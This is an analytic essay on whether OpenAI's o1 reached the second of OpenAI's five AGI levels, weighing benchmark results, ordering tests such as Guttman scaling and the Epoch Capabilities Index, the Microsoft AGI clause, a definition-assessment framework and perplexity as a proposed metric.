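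o1-preview did worse when the researchers added a relevant-sounding remark that had no effect on the answer. In one example, Liam buys 24 erasers, 10 notebooks and some paper at stated current prices, and the question includes a remark that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. It averaged 77.4% on such questions, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o.

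Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. Their evidence supports this better for the smaller models than for o1-preview, whose scores hardly changed until the irrelevant remarks were added. Critics have argued that many of the small differences between scores on the original and rewritten questions are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that this follows from the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. The fall to 77.4% is too large to dismiss as statistically insignificant, but it might partly reflect how people normally talk. Schoolchildren learn to expect that every number in a question is there for a reason, and some would probably make the same mistake on the question about Liam.

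### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

Several of the same Apple researchers returned to the subject in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper concentrated on newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it provides evidence about the kind of model o1 was rather than about o1 itself.

The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to reason for less time, although they had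 not reached their output limit. Giving them the correct algorithm made little difference to their accuracy.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had measured how much models could write out rather than how well they could reason. A model that has to list tens of thousands of moves will run out of space even if it has a correct method for finding them. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they could write one. He also noticed that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the researchers had counted them as failures by the models. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

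His objections do not account for every failure. Claude could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs but failed a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves, so neither lack of space nor impossibility explains that failure. A likelier explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and that river crossing is much rarer, which would fit what Valmeekam and McCoy had found with o1-preview.

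The dispute also affects what counts as problem solving. Most people would make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves, but that would not show that they cannot reason. Most would write a program instead if they knew how. A test that rules out programs measures patience and accuracy as much as reasoning, and a fair comparison would give people and models the same tools.

### A research benchmark with faulty answers

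o1-preview's score of 7.7% on SciCode, the benchmark of scientific programming, looks like its worst failure. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SciCode*, reserved 65 of their 80 problems for testing, so 7.7% means that it solved five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three and GPT-4o solved one. On the smaller problems that make up the main ones, o1-preview scored 28.5%, according to SciCode's leaderboard, compared with 26.0% for Claude.

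All-or-nothing scoring partly explains why the scores for main problems are so low. A typical problem has three parts. If a model had a 28.5% chance of solving each part independently, it would solve all three about 2% of the time. Tian and colleagues published no scores for individual scientists working under the same conditions. A biologist would presumably do badly on the quantum physics problems, so the benchmark cannot establish that o1-preview was worse than a person with a doctorate.

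Many of the reference answers were also wrong or impossible to reproduce. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists check all 65 test problems. They found 192 defects that caused the benchmark to reject correct solutions, affecting 91% of the main problems. Some reference answers were wrong, and some questions left a choice open when the grader accepted only one option. The specialists removed one problem that had no definite answer and corrected the rest.

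Hu and colleagues tested 12 recent models on both versions. The models solved between 9% and 27% of the main problems in the original and between 69% and 92% after the corrections. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 23.4% to 92.2%. These models received background notes written by scientists, which o1-preview did not have when it scored 7.7%, so their scores are not directly comparable with its score. But if a model that can solve nearly every problem scores only 23% on the faulty version, o1-preview's 7.7% must be much weaker evidence of poor ability than it seemed in 2024. Hu and colleagues did not retest o1-preview, so nobody knows how much its score would have risen.

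### Three rules and three verdicts

The results conflict, so deciding whether o1 reached level 2 requires a rule for combining them, which OpenAI never stated. The table below shows o1-preview's score divided by the score of a group of people on each of four tests. A ratio of 1 or more means that o1-preview did at least as well as the people.

| Test | o1-preview | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
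| Codeforces | 62nd percentile | 50th percentile, the median competitor | 1.24 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 73.3% | About 70%, experts with doctorates | 1.05 |
| SimpleBench | 41.7% | 83.7%, nine non-specialists | 0.50 |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 18% | About 75%, an unofficial figure | 0.24 |

o1-preview reaches the human level if a ratio of 1 on its best test is enough, since its best ratio is 1.24. It falls short if its average ratio (0.76) or its worst ratio (0.24) has to reach 1.

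The numbers are rough. A percentile measures rank rather than the share of correct answers, so the Codeforces ratio shows that o1-preview beat the median competitor but not by how much. The average is especially sensitive to how each test is scored, and it also depends on which tests the evaluator includes. If she added seven more exams on which o1-preview did as well as on the first two, the average would rise just above 1 and the model would pass without getting any better at simple puzzles. OpenAI's own list of results consisted mostly of exams.

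The full o1 would have come closer. Its ratios were 1.78 on Codeforces and 1.10 on GPQA Diamond. If it had done no better than o1-preview on the two puzzle tests, its average would have been 0.91. To reach 1, it would have needed scores about 50% higher than o1-preview's on both puzzle tests.

Judging a model by its best result is too lenient, because Deep Blue would pass on its chess alone. Requiring a model to equal people on every test is unfair when each test uses different people, because hardly any person would meet that standard. A physicist who can't program would fail on Codeforces, and a champion programmer might fail on GPQA Diamond.

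A fairer comparison would use the same kind of person throughout. A typical adult would lose badly to o1-preview on Codeforces and GPQA Diamond but beat it on SimpleBench and ARC-AGI-1. Whether the model meets the short wording, "human-level problem solving", then depends on how much each kind of problem matters. The AI Explained presenter implicitly gave more weight to the problems people usually bring to a chatbot when he claimed that o1 had surpassed the educated adult, and he had a reasonable case.

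The longer wording is harder for o1-preview to meet, because people with doctorates can generally solve the puzzles that other adults find easy. o1-preview did slightly better than these experts on advanced science but much worse than ordinary people on the SimpleBench puzzles. Its SimpleBench results are fairly strong evidence that it did not meet the longer wording, despite its science results.

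### What later models show about o1

Most of these weaknesses are poor guides to current AI. The best model on a later version of the SimpleBench leaderboard, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%, less than two points below the human average. On SciCode, scientists' errors had made recent models look worse than they were. Leaderboards may also report different SciCode scores. Epoch AI reports the share of smaller problems that a model solves, so recent scores near 60% should be compared with o1-preview's 28.5%, not its 7.7%.

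In December 2024, three months after o1's launch, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% when OpenAI gave it about 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Even the cheaper setting cost $26 per puzzle, while people would do one for about $5. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Chollet nevertheless considered the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles.

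The studies of planning, ciphers and irrelevant remarks are now two years old, and their results don't show whether newer models make the same mistakes. Given Astra's success with research-level mathematics, renaming a few blocks probably wouldn't still cause the best systems to fail, but only a new test could confirm that.

The success of o3 supports only part of what Altman said about o1. He had told the T-Mobile audience that o1 was at the beginning of level two and that its successors would improve quickly, and they did. The critics who doubted that this approach could ever cope with unfamiliar puzzles were too pessimistic.

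But the claim that o1 had already reached level two concerns what o1 could do in October 2024, so o3's later score does not establish it. If anything, that score makes the placement look less secure, because it shows how much o1-preview could still improve on puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI could reply that level two covers a wide range, with o1 near the bottom and o3 higher up. Without a stated pass mark, no one can check whether o1 falls within that range.

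New evidence can change the assessment of an old model if it reveals a fault in the original test. The corrections to SciCode show that o1-preview may have lost credit for correct programs. Rerunning o1-preview on the corrected problems could show that it deserved a higher score, which a successor's results cannot show. Outside researchers can no longer do this because OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview from the service that developers used to test it.

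## Whether the levels form a single order

A single number can describe an AI system only if every system that reaches a level also has the abilities of the levels below it. If a model could invent things but could not act for itself, "level 4" would wrongly imply that it could act for itself, and "level 2" would leave out its ability to invent.

Some scales are ordered by definition. A system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults at a task also outperforms 50% of them, so any system at DeepMind's Expert level for that task also meets the requirement for Competent. OpenAI's levels instead name different kinds of ability (talking, reasoning, acting, inventing and organising). Their definitions don't guarantee that a system that invents can also hold a conversation, so whether the levels form a single order is an empirical question.

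### A test for a ladder

In 1944, the social scientist Louis Guttman described a way to check for this kind of order. Suppose a teacher records whether each pupil can add, multiply and do long division. Long division involves multiplication, and multiplying large numbers involves addition, so a pupil who has a later skill should have the earlier ones too. If every pupil fits this pattern, the skills form a cumulative scale, or Guttman scale, and the number of skills a pupil has shows which ones they are. A pupil with two of the skills can add and multiply but can't do long division.

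Real data seldom fit perfectly, so researchers calculate a coefficient of reproducibility:

coefficient = 1 − errors ÷ cells

The cells are the yes-or-no entries in the table. One common way to count errors is to find the fewest entries that would have to change for every row to fit the pattern. A perfect scale scores 1, and by convention researchers look for at least 0.9.

The table below applies the test to six systems. It uses the short wordings of OpenAI's levels and assumes, as Altman claimed, that o1 reached the second. All 30 entries are judgements, and informed readers could dispute several.

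| System | 1: Converses | 2: Solves problems at a human level | 3: Takes actions | 4: Aids invention | 5: Does an organization's work | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| o1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
| Operator | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| AlphaFold | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
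| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |

With three errors in 30 cells, the coefficient is 0.90, which just reaches the conventional threshold, although half of the systems break the order. AlphaFold, which only predicts molecular structures, breaks it completely. If its highest ability decides its level, it is two levels above o1, but if it must meet every lower level first, it doesn't reach level 1, because it can't converse.

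The coefficient is lenient. AlphaFold counts as only one error, because changing its single "yes" to "no" makes the row fit. With five levels, no row can have more than two errors, so the coefficient can't fall below 0.6, and a table filled in by coin tosses would average about 0.78.

The result also depends on how the levels are worded. Under Bloomberg's longer descriptions (several days of action at level 3, original innovations at level 4), Operator, the car and AlphaFold would change from "yes" to "no" at those levels. Astra, OpenAI's own flagship, would arguably keep level 4 but lose level 3. It would then be the only error, and the coefficient would rise to about 0.97. The fit would look better mainly because most entries in the table would be "no".

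OpenAI could reply that it meant the levels only for general-purpose models. Leaving out AlphaFold and the car is reasonable for a company tracking its own products. But the order would then describe only how OpenAI expects its general-purpose models to develop, not AI in general.

### Manheim's two objections

The researcher David Manheim objected to both the name and the order of the levels in July 2024, soon after Bloomberg's report. His first objection was that OpenAI spoke of human-level AI while its upper levels described superintelligence. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: a "speed" kind, a mind vastly smarter than a human one, and a system that performs better by combining many smaller intellects. Manheim thought that level 4 could describe the second kind, if the AI made innovations that people had not managed to make, and that level 5 described the third.

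Manheim conceded that "vastly" is hard to judge, and that OpenAI might mean systems only as capable as people and their organisations. This weakens the objection to level 4, since an AI that merely equalled human inventors would be at the human level. The objection to level 5 is stronger, because no individual can do all the work of a large company. An AI that could would exceed every individual, even if it did no better than the company.

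His second objection was that numbering the levels implied that OpenAI knew what each one required and that the levels would arrive in that order. He doubted both, and suspected that the levels were mostly marketing. He called the five descriptions "conceptually distinct possible applications, pathways, or outcomes". Many people act independently without being able to solve problems like someone with a doctorate, and grocery stores, taxi companies and factories can run without employing anyone who has one. He wrote that GPT-5 might, for all anyone knew, be able to run an organisation but not innovate, or innovate but not work alone for several days.

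The shop and taxi examples work only under the doctorate wording of level 2. A taxi company still needs people who can solve ordinary problems, so it does not show that an agent could do without "human-level problem solving" in the looser sense. Weil's point that an agent must break a hard problem into steps is a fair reason to put reasoning before action. Putting invention before organisation is much harder to justify, because a taxi company can run for decades without inventing anything.

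### The order of arrival

Invention came early among narrow systems, with AlphaFold predicting protein structures well in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's general models followed the order at first. The company announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and released Operator, its first agent, four months later.

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it shared two further results on the gaps between prime numbers. In November, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, few people would deny that a model had aided invention.

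Agents had not become reliable over long tasks by then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI's announcement that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But according to OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents still rarely did high-level planning.

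These figures cover January to July 2026, before Astra's release, and an intervention might be anything from a rescue to a brief clarification. They also leave out the tasks at which the agents failed, so they don't fully measure reliability. Still, an agent that usually needs help within a working day is well short of acting alone for several days. Under the longer description of level 3, models were contributing to mathematics before they were dependable agents. This is close to the third mismatch Manheim imagined, an innovator that can't work alone. Under the short description, the order held, since Operator took actions in January 2025.

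Mathematics is also an unusual kind of invention because computers can check proofs. A model can therefore improve at proofs through the same kind of training that produced o1, and a new theorem may show stronger problem-solving, the ability in level 2, rather than a separate ability to invent. Finding a new medicine would be a better test of level 4, because researchers have to run trials and deal with unexpected results. If mathematics does count toward level 4, levels 2 and 4 partly measure the same ability, and it is unclear why acting should sit between them.

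### The levels of driving automation

Carmakers had already tried numbered levels. In 2014 the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) published its standard J3016 to give engineers a common way to describe how a driver and an automated system share the driving. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road safety agency NHTSA, summarizes the levels. At level 2 the person drives and monitors the road while the system continuously helps with both steering and speed. At level 3 the system drives, but the person must be available to take over. A level 4 system can drive without a human driver within a limited service area, and a level 5 system can do so on any road in any conditions.

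Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) write in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* that developers and journalists began to treat the categories of driving automation as steps towards full autonomy. On that reading, a higher number means a more advanced car, and level 5 is the obvious goal. Stayton and Stilgoe, who had spent three years interviewing and working with developers, consider level 5 an unattainable ideal because every vehicle depends on some conditions. A car that can drive in Phoenix might not be able to drive in Rome or New Delhi.

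The numbering of the driving automation levels is also a poor guide to difficulty. Level 3 may be harder to engineer than level 4, because someone who has not been driving must take control safely when the system reaches its limit. A company could sensibly skip level 3. Vehicles at the same level may also have little in common. Companies used "level 4" for both Waymo's cars on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles with their own infrastructure at Heathrow Airport.

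The SAE tried to correct the misreading in its 2018 revision by calling the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories without ranking them. It also denied that the levels represent merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. Stayton and Stilgoe doubt that this helped, since people expect numbered categories to have an order. They recommend dropping the numbers and describing the conditions in which a vehicle works.

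Unlike the SAE, OpenAI intended its levels to track progress, so readers who see a ladder have not misread the company. But the SAE published a long standard and still could not stop people from drawing conclusions that its levels didn't support, and OpenAI has given readers only a list of short labels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the SAE precedent more cautiously, adapting the driving levels to AI agents but only to grade autonomy.

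### Why one dimension might be enough

A good reply to these objections is that one underlying capability may drive all five abilities, with each level needing more of it than the one before. Models would then pass the levels in order, even though talking and inventing are different activities.

Benchmark results support this idea. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, and it was almost as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79).

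Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a more formal test on 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks approximate paid work or multi-step tool use, and the others cover areas such as academic knowledge and scientific coding. One dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, and the work benchmarks did not form a separate group. Models that did well on exams therefore tended to do well on simulated work.

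In a second test, Zhu hid the scores on one work benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. With the most accurate prediction methods, three dimensions gave slightly smaller errors than one, but with other methods they gave larger errors. One dimension captures most of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

It is also unclear why scores rise together. The main dimension in Zhu's data was strongly associated with release date. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons that new models are better at everything. In the "deep" world, developers can only improve a single general ability, which raises every score. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want every ability. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and useless at anything else, looked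 like a product of the contingent world, while early language models, which beat specialised systems at many language tasks, looked more like products of the deep world.

That analysis also found a weaker second dimension. Models at one end were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their general ability would suggest. The dimension was named "Claudiness" because several of Anthropic's Claude models were at that end, while GPT-5 was at the other. It was only borderline significant, but it matters for OpenAI's scale because it separates acting from some kinds of reasoning. A company that concentrates on agents can apparently get further with level 3 than with level 2, and another can do the reverse.

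### o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the single dimension to use. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

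When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. When its capability is one unit higher, the expected score is 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 95% on one with a slope of 3. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through a third that took some of each model's tests.

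The size of the units is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original study, those models scored 1.81 and 2.65 for capability, and o1 scored 2.28. This puts o1 56% of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which would give it an ECI of about 141. Its published value is slightly higher because Epoch keeps refitting the index as new scores arrive.

The index also predicts agency to some extent. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' "time horizons", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Index scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their fitted formula gives about 7 minutes for GPT-4o and 46 minutes for o1, so better scores on ordinary benchmarks went with the ability to complete longer tasks independently.

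The table uses values that Epoch AI calculated in September 2026, except for Claude Fable 5.2's record score, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
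| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 174 | Not reported |

o1-preview was clearly ahead of GPT-4o, which supports Altman's view that OpenAI had made a real advance. But GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored slightly higher than o1-preview. If a score of 135 were enough for OpenAI level 2, GPT-4.5 would be a "Reasoner" too. Anyone who wants the level to mean a new kind of ability can't define it by a model's position on this index.

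The index has no point marked "human level" either, and adding one would be difficult. The formula implies that a more capable test-taker should do better on every benchmark. A typical adult would beat o1-preview on SimpleBench but lose to it on GPQA Diamond, so no single value for the adult could fit both results. One dimension works fairly well for comparing language models with each other, but OpenAI's level 2 requires comparing a model with people.

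Models with the same score can differ in ways that matter to users. In *AI #195*, Zvi wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to Astra, matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. In *AI #197*, he concluded that the new Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he still relied mostly on Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression, but such a difference would not show up in a shared level or score.

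OpenAI never stated an upper limit for level 2. If the level ends only where a model is claimed just as plainly to have reached level 3, it runs from o1-preview, which scores about 136, to Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174. That 38-point range is more than five times the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, which Altman put on different levels. More than 100 models in Epoch's September table score at least as high as o1-preview, and all of them would be at level 2 unless someone placed them higher.

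The comparison of distances depends on the index's assumptions. Epoch treats a gain of 10 points as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals come from the statistical model, as they do with IQ. A different statistical model could stretch or shrink the 38 points without changing the order of the systems. The end date of level 2 is equally a matter of choice. If Operator's short errands were enough for level 3, level 2 ended in January 2025, when o1 had the highest score and the best models had gained only about 7 points since o1-preview.

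## Who assigns the level, and what depends on it

OpenAI never published a threshold for its second level, so the only judgment on whether o1 had reached it was Altman's. Little besides reputation seems to have depended on that judgment. A judgment that OpenAI had built AGI would have mattered more, because for years the company's contracts with Microsoft, its main backer, tied money and legal rights to AGI.

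### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and eventually committed a total of $13 billion, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on the dispute over Astra. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider and got an exclusive licence to sell products built on OpenAI's models. By the essay's figures, the partnership brought Microsoft about $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, most of it from selling computing power.

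Under an unusual exception in the licence, Microsoft's rights would cover only technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI in the Charter's sense. The AI Explained presenter read this rule out in an October 2024 video. The exception was meant to protect OpenAI's mission, since AGI would be too important to become one company's property. But the Charter's definition is loose, and the board that had to apply it belonged to OpenAI, which would no longer have to license its new technology to Microsoft once the board declared AGI.

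In December 2024 the press reported that OpenAI and Microsoft also had a financial definition of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models* describes it as a $100 billion return on investment. Huxiu describes it as a system's ability to generate about $100 billion in profit, and dates it to Microsoft's 2023 investment. The contract is private, so outsiders can't check which wording is right. Either version would be easier to apply than "most economically valuable work", but it would measure commercial success. A narrow product could therefore qualify if it sold extremely well, and a machine that equalled people at everything could fail because it was too expensive to run.

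On 28 October 2025, as OpenAI reorganised its business, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced a different procedure. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Suppose OpenAI earned $40 billion a year and owed Microsoft a tenth of it, a rate invented for this example. If the panel had verified AGI a year earlier, OpenAI would have owed $4 billion less.

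Accounts from 2026 seem to conflict over whether the panel survived, mainly because they describe different months. On 27 February the companies jointly said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, as Willison records. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that replaced the AGI condition with dates. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The published terms mention neither AGI nor the panel. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, concludes that the "until AGI" condition has gone.

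| Date | Who or what decided that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | A financial threshold of about $100 billion | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Revenue sharing, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods (until 2030 at the latest) |
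| 27 February 2026 | No change | No change |
| 27 April 2026 | Nobody named in the published terms | Nothing in the published terms; the licence runs through 2032 and the payments through 2030 |

The panel's verdict could also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but the April terms cover only the licence to models and products. The companies have not said publicly whether the panel keeps any function. Brockman told reporters in September that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report that Siegler quotes. His remark suggests that the panel has nothing left to decide, though it is weaker evidence than the text of the contract would be.

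### Whether the levels were meant to postpone AGI

The AI Explained presenter pointed out that the clause created an incentive to push the definition of AGI "as far away as possible". He asked whether this incentive had prompted OpenAI's five levels, since he took only the top level to be AGI.

The incentive he described was mainly Microsoft's, because Microsoft would lose its rights when AGI arrived. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, but it also needed Microsoft's money and computers, and a declaration could have provoked a legal fight between them. OpenAI also had reason to fear that a declaration would attract regulators. It therefore had motives both to say AGI was near and to say it was far away, and no one could have predicted its choice from its interests alone.

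The presenter offered no evidence that the clause had led to the levels, and little in the published record supports his suspicion. If Huxiu's date is right, the financial definition was in place the year before OpenAI showed its staff the levels, so the five-stage chart would not have changed what the contract required. The chart also doesn't place AGI at any level, so it is a poor way to delay declaring AGI.

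The timing of Brockman's announcement fits the suspicion better. He welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" about four months after the companies dropped the trigger, as one would expect if the contract had been keeping OpenAI's executives quiet. But one would expect the same if Astra were simply much better than earlier models, and Huxiu declines to infer a motive from the order of events. The executives also gave different accounts of whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to the essay, Altman had told *Time* about a week earlier that OpenAI was not quite there, though he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI.

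Moving AGI to the top of a scale would not help o1 reach level two. OpenAI had an incentive to rate o1 generously, because investors like to hear that a company has reached a milestone. Altman made his claim at DevDay in the same week that news broke of a funding round valuing the company at $157 billion.

Altman's interest in the result is a good reason to check his claim that o1 reached level two, but it doesn't show that the claim was wrong. Someone else has to assess o1, and they need criteria for deciding whether a model has reached that level. Altman's failure to provide those criteria was a bigger problem than his interest in the result.

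### A method for judging definitions and their authors

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes DAF-AGI, a tool for examining both a definition of AGI and the people who control it. Aguilera Briones works in design science, where researchers build a tool for a practical problem and then evaluate it. DAF-AGI assesses whether independent, competent people could use a given definition to determine whether a system is AGI, rather than judging systems itself.

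An evaluator rates the definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Testability: whether it comes with a test or threshold whose result others could reproduce.
2. Generality: whether it requires breadth across domains that nobody can change after seeing a system's results, or success under conditions the system was not prepared for.
3. Autonomy: whether it states if a system must act by itself. A clear "no" rates as highly as a clear "yes", and only silence rates low.
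4. Comparison: whether it specifies which people, or what other standard, the system has to match.
5. Stability: whether the same rule gives comparable results over time, with a record of any revisions.

Aguilera Briones applied the criteria to five kinds of definition, using one example of each.

| Kind of definition | Example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
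| Task performance | His own composite of common claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work | OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Graded levels | DeepMind's grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human psychometrics | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency | Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

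He then took a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks, and tested it against each kind of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. A definition based on task performance could support the argument if people accepted the choice of tasks. The economic definition could not settle the question without evidence that machines had replaced workers. The systems rated only as Emerging on DeepMind's grid, and they failed to meet the psychometric and learning definitions. He suggested that the argument appeals to people partly because the phrase "well-educated adult" brings to mind someone competent across the whole range of human thinking, while the argument requires success only at "many" tasks.

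The ratings are less secure than they look in the table. Aguilera Briones assembled the definition in the lowest row himself, so its faults are partly his own. The psychometric definition's high rating for testability is generous, since Hendrycks and colleagues let graders choose their own tests. Aguilera Briones also selected all the examples and rated them alone. He concedes that this makes his result a plausibility argument, and that nobody yet knows whether other evaluators would agree.

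Aguilera Briones's treatment of self-grading is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the ratings. The evaluator also records, without scoring, who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones holds that a laboratory's interest does not make its definition false, and he tells evaluators not to infer a motive from a benefit. But the interest does make the definition less fit to serve as a public standard, just as people would distrust a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, whatever its technical merits.

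He did not assess OpenAI's five levels. Under his rules, level 2 would probably rate low on testability, because OpenAI published no test, and on generality, because whoever makes the claim can choose the problems. It might rate as partial on autonomy, since the separate level for agents implies that a reasoner need not act on its own. The term "human-level" would rate low on comparison, though the wording about people with doctorates might rate as partial. Level 2 would rate low on stability because OpenAI had called the levels a work in progress and published no rule for changing them. The record of who controlled the level would list OpenAI as the author of the criterion, Altman as the person who certified o1, and no outside verifier. It would also note that OpenAI could revise the criterion.

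### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI has since proposed using perplexity, a number that could replace such verdicts. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported that on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged developers to adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and that Altman backed him. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman made the proposal company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

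Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The evaluator goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and notes the probability, p, that the model had given to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

If each word in "Dogs chase cats" is one token and a model gives the words probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model, giving each word a probability of 1/2, would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

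In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity falls from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.0 at the forecast level.

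Pachocki supports the measure by arguing that the most surprising new abilities have come from better prediction, which developers achieve in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, but a model's predictions can keep improving. The score also means the same thing whether people or AI systems did the research behind the model. This matters to him because he thinks AI could bring a sudden run of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, faster than researchers can improve their methods of monitoring models.

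Perplexity misses much of the improvement that came with o1. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's progress came mostly from reasoning and other post-training. A scale based on perplexity alone would therefore probably not have placed o1 at a new level, even though o1's mathematics scores were several times higher than its predecessor's.

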